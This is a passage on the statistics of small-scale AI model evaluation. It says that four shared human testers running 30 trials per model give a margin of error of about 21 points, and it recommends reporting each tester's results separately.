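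The smaller protocol protects against the most obvious biases, but four people still aren't a representative sample. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* points out that statistical advice for AI evaluation tends to assume large benchmarks, and a mixed model would estimate the differences between four testers very poorly. With the standard deviations used above and 30 trials per model, four shared testers give a 95% margin of error of about 21 points. A team of this size can find serious failures and large differences, but shouldn't use the result to choose between two similar models. It should report each tester's results separately so readers can see whether the overall gap comes from one person.
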